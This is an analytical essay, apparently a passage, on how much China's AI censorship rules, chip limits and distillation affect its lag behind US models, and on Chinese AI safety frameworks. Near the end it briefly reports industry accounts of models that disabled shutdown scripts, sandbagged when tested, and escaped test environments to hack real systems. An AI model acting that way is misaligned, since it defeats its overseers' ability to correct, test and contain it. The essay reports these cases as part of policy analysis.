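In July 2024, Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* suggested that the demands of China's political system could do more than American chip restrictions to help America win the AI race. Chinese companies had started late, and they also had to search their training data for sensitive material and spend time and computing power on guardrails instead of on better models. Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. That is at least ten times the minimum in the technical standard, so compliance may have taken more work than the written rules require.

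Stephen Roach predicted in 2023 that censorship would leave China with small language models. He was wrong about size, at least. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calls it by far the largest open-weight model, and larger than the original GPT-4. But Roach's underlying worry could still be right, because even an enormous model can be worse than it would have been with better data.

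In the South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, Marianne Lu, an undergraduate at Stanford, argued that censorship constrained only public chatbots and that most of the economic and military gains would come from other systems, such as a Huawei model that helps prevent rock bursts in mines. Lu expected China's lagging chip industry and the emigration of its best researchers to hold it back more than censorship would. Employees of Chinese technology companies had told Lu that they didn't find the rules particularly burdensome.

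The point about mining has little bearing on frontier capability, because the most advanced laboratories build general models, and a company may use the same model for its censored chatbot and for writing code. Lu's emphasis on chips has held up better.

### How far behind are they?

To measure a lag in months, researchers need a scale on which they can place both countries' models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets a capability $C$. Each benchmark gets a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

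$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Because the method estimates capability and difficulty together, researchers can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

They then look up when American models first reached the Chinese model's level. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before Kimi K3. The same method, applied to Epoch AI's scores, gives a lag of about seven months for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. That model came out in November 2025 and scored 145.1, between a Gemini model from March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 from April. The gap seems to have narrowed between the two Moonshot releases, although the margins of error are wide.

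CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind leading American models. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
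| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's set of benchmarks | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own estimate | 3 to 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

DeepSeek and CAISI may disagree mainly because they used different tests and combined the results differently, though DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to report a small gap, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. CAISI's method resembles Epoch's, and *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which statisticians developed the standard methods. Thousands of students may take a school exam, but only a few dozen AI models matter for this comparison, and many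 of them are closely related.

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the statistics. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, by scaling01's count. Kimi K3 is very good at these, and it came first in a contest for building attractive web pages. But it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

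Kimi K3 also trailed the best American models badly in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals don't explain its low scores.

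If text missing because of censorship were the main reason Kimi K3 trails American models, the gap should be largest in subjects like recent history and law, not in advanced mathematics and software exploits. But if censorship training caused a general loss of ability, that loss could appear in any subject, including mathematics.

Stanford University's AI Index gives the American lead as 2.7 percent. This is a difference in score, and how many months it represents depends on how fast scores are rising. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when its score was only 2.8 percent lower.

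All these comparisons use release dates, and American companies don't release everything they have. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch in April. The blogger scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take roughly nine to eleven months from that launch to match it, and guesses that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the true gap. American release delays make the measured gap smaller, while a slow approval procedure in China would make it larger.

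In the newest estimate, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models could trail American ones by up to nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). He attributed the possible lag to export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and the crackdown on distillation.

### Computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking took $4.2 \times 10^{24}$, about a sixteenth as many.

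Capability doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. By the same estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much computing power as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only 2.4 points higher on the index. The shortage may hurt more in research, since AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips can test fewer ideas and has trouble checking whether those that work in a small model also work in a large one.

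A laboratory with much less hardware than the leaders can copy ideas that have already worked for them, but copying is slow. The laboratory first has to work out what the leaders did, and then a new training run might take months (Epoch AI uses three as an example). A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Such a laboratory should expect to be several months behind, whether or not its government censors anything.

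France's Mistral AI offers a rough comparison, because it also has far less computing power than the American leaders but isn't based in China. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, released three weeks later, scored 141.8. Medium 3 was not built to be Mistral's largest model, and the two companies' budgets may have differed a lot. Still, being based outside China was not enough to put Mistral ahead of DeepSeek.

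Chips don't fully explain the gap either. In July 2026, scaling01 found Google behind the leading Chinese laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index, even though Google had plenty of computing power. Money and people also matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

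### Learning from American models

Chinese laboratories have made up for part of the shortage through distillation. The evidence on how much it helps is patchy, but Epoch AI thinks it could let a laboratory reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained using R1 scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. That training took only about 4 billion tokens of text, whereas MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

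If distillation is equivalent to tripling a laboratory's computing power, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power competes as though it had about a third. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can cover the full tenfold gap. Small models learn less from a stronger model, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in the same way scored only 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. American companies can also withhold their best models, or make it harder to collect answers from the ones they sell.

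### The delays of November 2026

American companies and the US government have recently made these workarounds harder. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against distillation. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Chinese companies had been renting such chips abroad because they couldn't import them.

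Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. The same person thought the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect while Z.ai was still training the model, so it may well cause further delay but probably doesn't explain much of the original one.

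On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. If the CAC's approval procedure had caused GLM-5.5's delay, it might have delayed GLM-5.4 too, unless officials treated the smaller model as a routine update.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it trains its models on rented computing power abroad. It usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects this to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas access, which would delay Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy. It is also looking for more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own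 data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

Tencent, a much larger company, reported the same problem on 18 November. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that limits on renting and building computing capacity might delay the next version of its Hunyuan model, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). iFeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026) notes that Tencent had been releasing a major version every two months on average in 2026. But Lau also said that Chinese suppliers would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), and that Tencent's training was becoming more efficient every year.

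None of these accounts mentions content controls as a cause of delay. But Reuters was investigating American restrictions, so its sources may have had no reason to bring up Chinese ones.

### What the laboratories call their main constraint

Another Tencent executive blamed computing power before Lau did. In August 2026, Tang Daosheng, who runs the company's cloud business, responded in an internal magazine to critics who thought Tencent was slow at AI. He wrote that a severe company-wide shortage of computing power had slowed both model training and products (郑 2026, *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*). Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, has said the gap with the United States may be widening, a remark Epoch AI quotes in its discussion of China's chip shortage.

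These statements are weaker evidence than they look. It is politically safe for a Chinese executive to blame Washington in public but much riskier to blame the Party's content rules, so an executive who thought the rules were the bigger problem would probably keep quiet. A chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a company that has fallen behind for other reasons.

In 2024, insiders described slow approvals and repeated tuning to the Financial Times and Bit Wise. They had less to fear because they spoke anonymously, but they didn't say that censorship had made their models worse at reasoning.

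Companies' actions may be a better guide than their statements. Moonshot is searching Europe for computing power, and Z.ai has invested in its own data centre. Alibaba, meanwhile, trained more censorship into Qwen3, after relying mostly on outside filters for QwQ. It would have had good reason to avoid this if its own tests had shown a large loss of ability. Alibaba may have accepted some loss to satisfy officials, but probably not one that put it far behind DeepSeek and Moonshot.

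### Working back from the gap to its causes

A small gap might seem to put a limit on the damage from censorship. If Chinese models are seven months behind, surely content controls can't cost them more than seven months. But this doesn't follow, because China may also have advantages that bring its models forward. In a simple model, the gap is

$$G = C + R - A,$$

where $C$ is the delay from content controls, $R$ the delay from other handicaps such as scarce chips, and $A$ the time that China gains from its advantages, such as being able to copy the leaders. Suppose $R$ is nine months. With advantages worth two months, a seven-month gap leaves nothing for censorship to explain. With advantages worth six months, censorship accounts for four. If they were worth ten, it would account for eight, more than the whole gap.

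Changes in the gap over time are better evidence of the effect of content controls than the gap's size. If the controls made Chinese progress 10 percent slower than it would otherwise be, Chinese models would fall another tenth of a month behind every month. Between August 2023, when the Interim Measures took effect, and the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, that would have added about three and a half months to the gap. Instead, Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier than the average leading Chinese model since 2023. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. If content controls did slow progress by 10 percent, something else must have more than offset the slowdown. Distillation might have, since Chinese laboratories seem to have used it increasingly over this period.

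This test would miss a fixed delay. If censorship delayed every Chinese model by two months, the gap would be two months larger but would not grow. Researchers could look for such a delay by watching the gap after a sharp change in the rules, but there hasn't been one since 2023. Even the national standard of November 2025 kept nearly all the old requirements.

Access to chips and American models changed sharply in 2026, and companies' schedules began to slip. Moonshot's estimate implies that losing overseas computing power would add at least six months between releases, roughly the size of the whole measured gap. This forecast comes from people close to the company, who may exaggerate, but it makes it plausible that hardware alone could account for the gap. Epoch AI also guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in capability has stayed fairly stable because the gap in computing power has.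 A constant slowdown from censorship would fit that pattern too, so the stronger evidence is that schedules have shifted with American restrictions while China's content rules stayed much the same.

Index scores also show roughly how much damage censorship training would have to do to cause a given delay. By scaling01's estimate, Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year on Epoch's index, so one point represents a little under a month of progress. To set Kimi K3 back by three months, censorship training would have to lower its score by about 3.5 points. That is more than the 2.4 points DeepSeek's R1 gained from its May 2025 update. If censorship training had done that much damage to R1, Perplexity would probably have seen the model's mathematics and reasoning improve when it trained the censorship out, unless the damage was permanent. Instead, Perplexity found them about the same. A loss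 of half a point, or about two weeks of progress, could easily have gone unnoticed.

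## Does the Chinese state offset the cost of its own controls?

The Chinese government wants AI to be powerful as well as politically compliant, so it has good reason to offset any burden its content controls place on developers. Officials can relax rules that companies find too burdensome. They have relaxed many rules since 2023, though seldom the political ones. Political control can also create business for AI companies, because police and censors buy their products. The evidence that these purchases support AI development is good for facial recognition but weak for the language models at today's frontier.

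### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) is a translation of that draft. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July, were milder in most respects:

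| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Accuracy of answers | Must be true and accurate | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Effective measures" to increase all four |
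| Forbidden answers | Filter them, and retrain within three months so they don't recur | Stop and remove them, correct the model by means such as retraining, and report to officials; no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every product, before it serves the public | Only services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Users | Real names required; profiling banned | Neither clause survives |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Up to termination of the service, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension of the service; no fine |
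| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values; no subversion, separatism and so on | Much the same list, plus harm to national security or the nation's image |

The change to the training data clause probably mattered most for frontier AI. A laboratory that pretrains on trillions of words can't ensure that all the text is true and objective, so the draft, read strictly, would have outlawed ordinary pretraining. The new scope also made clear that a laboratory may train and use a model in-house without filing. The draft was less clear because DigiChina's English translation covers research and development in general, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only research and development for a public service.

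The three-month deadline would have constantly burdened providers. If users reported ten new forbidden answers a day, a provider would have had about 900 deadlines pending at any time, although one round of retraining could have dealt with many of them. Refusal training is also most likely to damage a model's reasoning when it is rushed.

*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, attributes several of these changes to comments from legal experts and from firms including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that Baidu lobbied quietly while Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar, titled an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, less than two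 weeks after the comment period closed. It issued the rules jointly with six other agencies, and the second signatory was the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy.

The companies won almost no concessions on politics. Officials also gave themselves stronger inspection powers, which Sun and Zeng interpret as letting them demand the actual training data and algorithms, where the draft asked only for descriptions. Dropping the fine saved large companies little, since the maximum was about $14,000 according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to "core values of socialism"*. The final text kept suspension as a penalty, which would cost a company with a popular chatbot far more.

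It is unclear how much the softening helped in practice, since officials might never have enforced the draft literally. Carnegie notes that the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms had clauses too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". The CAC also reversed some of the softening by starting to test models before launch, a step the published Measures don't describe.

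### The promise of cheaper filing

In August 2024 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models, reduce compliance costs for enterprises", in Bit Wise's translation. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering sorting models by risk and putting only the riskier ones through the full procedure. The CAC had relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because it couldn't keep up with applications. The promise may therefore reflect the agency's own workload as much as concern for AI companies.

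The clearest sign of easing is the lighter registration for apps that call a model the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has already listed. In May and June 2026, local offices registered 68 such apps while the CAC completed 120 full filings, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In September and October, the CAC counted 224 registrations and 133 filings. Registrations' share of new entries rose from 36 to 63 percent between the two periods.

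Stricter enforcement probably explains part of that rise. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign whose targets included AI products that had skipped filing or registration. Huawei's app store started checking generative AI services for filing and content labels. In November Apple added a page where developers can declare the status of generative AI apps for mainland China (TechNode, *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China*, 2026). Many of the newly registered apps may have previously operated without any paperwork.

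A frontier laboratory gains from light registration only indirectly. Its own chatbot still needs the full filing, but simpler paperwork for other companies' apps brings more paying customers to its filed model.

### Do officials tighten when they feel strong?

Carnegie's 2025 account places these concessions in a longer cycle. When China's leaders think the country is behind in technology, they loosen the rules to help it catch up, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. An economic boom also encourages tighter control, because the cost of regulation then looks affordable.

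| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America or ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules; national AI law postponed |
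| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Signs of tightening |

If Carnegie is right, content controls can't hold Chinese AI back much for long, because a visible lag would lead officials to relax them. But officials would have to notice the lag and blame the rules for it. In 2023, companies could point to a clause that nobody could obey. If political training makes a model slightly worse at reasoning, companies have no such clause to point to, and the developer may not know about the problem.

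Carnegie's account also rests on only three turning points, which several other explanations would fit equally well. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 hit private tutoring and e-commerce as hard as it hit AI, so confidence in AI can't have been its main cause. Carnegie itself mentions two other possible causes, Xi Jinping's consolidation of power and the Party's centenary in 2021.

The cycle predicts tighter control when Chinese AI is strong, so events since DeepSeek's breakthrough are a test of it. Several fit the prediction. China adopted rules for labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and some of the company's staff reportedly handed over their passports. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human companions (Picozza, *China’s draft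 regulations on human-like AI*).

The 2026 campaign went further. In its first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed nine open datasets that broke the rules, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Zhejiang's regulators told companies to improve their models' screening, check the safety of their training text and retest their models often. By September, officials had acted against another 2,400 websites and apps in the next phase, Xinhua reported.

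Other evidence doesn't fit the cycle as well. The CAC completed slightly more filings in each two-month period from May to October 2026, while the campaign was under way. The national standard that took effect in November 2025 dropped some of the older text's demands but kept its political thresholds. Officials have punished misuse and missing paperwork more severely, but they haven't made it noticeably harder for an established laboratory to train or launch a strong model. Some of the tougher enforcement may reflect the growing number of people who use and misuse AI.

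Carnegie offers another explanation for the easing, unrelated to the race against America. Officials may have concluded that an occasional bad answer about Tiananmen does the Party little harm, because a chatbot gives each answer to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. That would explain why approvals kept rising after Chinese AI had become strong, and it would make the easing more durable than we would expect from the cycle.

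Carnegie also treats the increase from 64 filings in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign that the state trusts its ability to control chatbots. But the Measures applied for only the last four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose only from about 14 filings to about 20.

The delays that Chinese laboratories reported in November 2026 may provide a better test of whether confidence drives policy. If it does, and American restrictions make Chinese models fall further behind, Beijing should ease its content rules in 2027. If Beijing keeps tightening them while its laboratories fall behind, the cycle is a poor guide to its policy.

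### When police demand pays for AI

Political control could also strengthen AI directly by creating demand for it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on facial recognition in China in *AI-tocracy*. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, they identified 9,267 instances of unrest there between 2014 and 2020 in a global database of news events, and examined nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

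They found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, reports that government surveillance contracts also increased the suppliers' total software production by 48.6 percent.

The link to unrest makes this more convincing than a simple comparison of companies with and without contracts. Police might choose suppliers that were about to grow anyway. A local protest increases police demand for reasons unrelated to any supplier's prospects, although it doesn't determine which supplier wins the contract. The number of programs is also a poor measure of how advanced they are.

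Government customers can supply data as well as money. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that censorship and surveillance discourage creative research, but that surveillance also gives developers more and better data than they could get in a freer country. China's chances of leading in AI, it argues, depend on this trade-off. The argument fits facial recognition well, because police hold huge collections of images that companies would struggle to gather themselves.

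### Language models for censors

Chinese censors now use language models too. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Their report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, *The party's AI*, draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI censorship platforms and sell them to smaller companies, which need them because Chinese law makes companies police their own users.

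This market lowers the cost of compliance, but it is mostly not a state subsidy. When a small video site buys Tencent's tool, the site pays Tencent, and it spends much of that money only because the law requires it. The trade could still help frontier AI if it moved money from companies that don't build advanced models to companies that do.

State money is more visible in models for minority languages. Ryan and colleagues report that the government is developing, and in some cases testing, systems that monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, video and audio. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this work, and the market is too small for companies to improve them, so the state provides the resources. Police, courts and prisons also buy language-model systems, and the speech technology company iFlytek is a major supplier.

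A leaked dataset gives some idea of what a censorship model learns. According to Global Voices, the 300-gigabyte dataset contains 133,000 pieces of content, with instructions for a language model to sort them into 38 categories, from sports to sensitive politics. Nobody has established who made it, so it doesn't prove a state purchase.

The state has a large budget it could draw on. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. If, for illustration, 1 percent of that went to language models, it would provide about $2 billion a year, a large sum for a start-up like Moonshot. Public evidence doesn't show anything close to that amount reaching the leading laboratories. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, also says it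 is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost of keeping order.

### Does the result carry over to frontier models?

In the working-paper version of their study, Beraja and colleagues set two conditions for autocracy and innovation to strengthen each other. The technology must increase the autocrat's power, and the autocrat's demand must also lead to innovation in other applications. Facial recognition met both. Language models meet the first when censors use them, though the Party also has to control public chatbots.

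The second condition is harder to meet. A system that recognises protesters can, with modest changes, recognise customers or employees, and police images help with all of these tasks. But a model that sorts posts into 38 categories needs examples of forbidden speech, which do little to teach a model to prove theorems or write software. Frontier laboratories need difficult problems with checkable answers and, above all, computing power. Government contracts can help pay for chips, but American export controls limit how many advanced chips a Chinese company can buy.

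China's history also counts against a large spillover. By the early 2020s, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, with heavy state demand behind them. ChatGPT then showed that China had fallen behind in language models. Most of the Chinese companies that have since come closest to the frontier have other origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Qwen out of an online retailer. If the benefits of surveillance contracts carried over easily to language models, the facial recognition companies should have had a head start.

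Future censorship might demand more advanced models. Today's systems still rely on people to judge ambiguous posts, partly because users keep inventing puns and code words and repression leaves little honest speech to train the systems on. An automated censor would need a very good understanding of language and current events to recognize a new joke about Xi Jinping. But police could pay to use a model that a laboratory had already built for general use. Their fees would help the laboratory just as any other customer's would, so political control would not be a special source of progress.

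Censorship may have helped Chinese developers more by keeping out competitors. Carnegie observes that regulation and censorship shielded Chinese technology companies from major Western rivals after 2017, which helped them grow quickly. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC have foreign AI services blocked if they break Chinese rules. The extra protection for chatbots is probably modest, though, because OpenAI doesn't accept registrations from China anyway.

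The state also supports AI for purely economic reasons. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and the national AI plan of 2017 directed such funds towards AI. This money may well speed up AI development more than content controls slow it, but the government could spend it without imposing those controls.

### Diverted talent and cautious companies

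Political demand could also slow frontier AI by taking engineers and chips away from it, since Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance build both advanced models and censorship platforms. Little evidence shows how large this effect is. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements, but these were for content reviewers, not researchers who design frontier models. The number of machine learning engineers and chips each company assigns to censorship would be a better measure, but companies don't publish it.

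There is more evidence that companies are cautious. If a suspension would cost a company ten million times what it earns from one useful answer, the company should refuse any question with more than a one-in-ten-million chance of getting it suspended. Vague rules make this worse because developers can't be sure which questions are safe. The standard's cap on refusing legitimate questions discourages such caution, but it applies to a test that developers can prepare for. Bit Wise expected some companies to avoid the problem by concentrating on business customers.

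So far this caution has affected what models say far more than what companies try to build. Moonshot trained the enormous Kimi K3 despite the rules. Carnegie worries that success will make companies more timid. Chinese developers used to have wide latitude over their own policies, but the Party now watches them closely, and they may hesitate to depart from what they think it wants. Official attention can also deter foreign investors and customers.

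The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff could affect research more directly. Authorities have advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, which cuts them off from some conversations where ideas spread. They have also told headhunters to stop approaching DeepSeek's employees, which helps the company keep its team but makes it harder for rival Chinese laboratories to hire from it. These measures protect technical secrets, so a government concerned about security would have reason to adopt them even if it did not censor chatbots.

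## How does protecting the regime differ from guarding against catastrophe?

China's filing procedure mostly tests a model's answers to the public. People who worry about AI catastrophes care more about what a model can do, such as help a terrorist make a pathogen, break into the computers that run a power grid, or pursue a goal in ways its developers can't stop. Limits meant to protect the Communist Party's rule and its control of information are regime-security restraint, while limits meant to prevent mass harm are catastrophic-risk restraint. China enforces a lot of regime-security restraint. It has written a good deal about catastrophic-risk restraint but requires little of it.

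| | Regime-security restraint | Catastrophic-risk restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Speech that weakens the Party or its control of information | Mass harm from weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control |
| What triggers a rule | Offering a service to the mainland public | A dangerous ability, even in a model nobody has released |
| Stage it acts on | Launch and the running service, with some rules on training | Training and internal use, as well as release |
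| What testers measure | What the model says and which questions it refuses | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards survive an attack |
| Who enforces it in China | The CAC and its provincial offices | Mostly the developers themselves |
| What passing proves | The model usually avoids forbidden content when asked plainly | Testers couldn't find the dangerous ability, or couldn't get past the safeguards |

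The Interim Measures apply only when the public has access to a model. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and only the laboratory's staff use it. The Measures exempt that model, but a chatbot that writes birthday poems for anyone in mainland China has to go through filing. A rule against catastrophe would cover the first model and exempt the chatbot, since a thief could steal the first model's weights and an employee could misuse it.

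Pass marks also mean different things. The Chinese standard asks a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. If the subject is Tiananmen, the Party can probably live with the other 5 percent. But someone who wants a weapon can keep asking. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

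which is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 92 percent after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, and one useful answer is a long way from a weapon. Still, a refusal rate on plainly worded questions is poor evidence about a determined attacker, which is why safety testers attack a model's safeguards on purpose.

The two kinds of restraint overlap. The standard lists terrorism as a violation of core socialist values, so giving bomb-making instructions would count against a model in its political tests. Developers also use refusal training and output filters for both purposes.

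### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates it both ways. *Anquan* is "Safety" in the title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The framework is the latest official guidance on AI risks from TC260, which also wrote the chatbot standard.

The committee's list of *anquan* risks includes chatbots that make up facts, robots that injure people, models that deceive their testers, and foreign export controls that cut off China's chip supply. An English speaker would call the injuries a safety problem and the loss of chips a security problem, and might not use either word for the made-up facts.

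Translated Chinese statements about AI "safety" are hard to interpret. An official who promises to strengthen AI safety may mean keeping advanced systems under human control, preventing data leaks or blocking forbidden speech. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, contacts close to China's regulators said that the working definition of "safety" was security and information control, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, keeps both meanings by using "safety/security", as in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

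"Safety" can refer to either aim, and the harm an official names or the test an agency runs is a better guide to which one is meant. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that evaluates models, now separates the two. Its February 2026 benchmark has separate categories for content safety and "frontier safety", which covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

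### Three versions of a framework

TC260 has published its guidance on AI risks three times, under the direction of the CAC, and has given catastrophe more space each time. In the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (9 September 2024), the committee said it could not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

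The September 2025 version covered weapons in much more detail. TC260 acknowledged that AI could help extremists obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommended keeping sensitive data from those fields out of training. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and a "one-click control". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) wrote that this version also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models. They thought its remedy unsatisfying, since TC260 proposed only to strengthen assessments of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

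By September 2026 the committee could point to industry reports, cited in Version 3.0, of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working and of others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Some models had broken out of a test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 now writes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, at a speed and in a direction that humans may be unable to predict or control. It calls for work on shared norms for "catastrophic risks" and devotes an appendix to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

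Version 3.0 also keeps the older concerns. It covers training data that leads a model to produce illegal information, and its opening principles make innovation and development the top priority.

Emergency planning is similarly mixed. China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, puts AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. But the guidelines a standards body issued later that year for responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

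### What China's leaders have said

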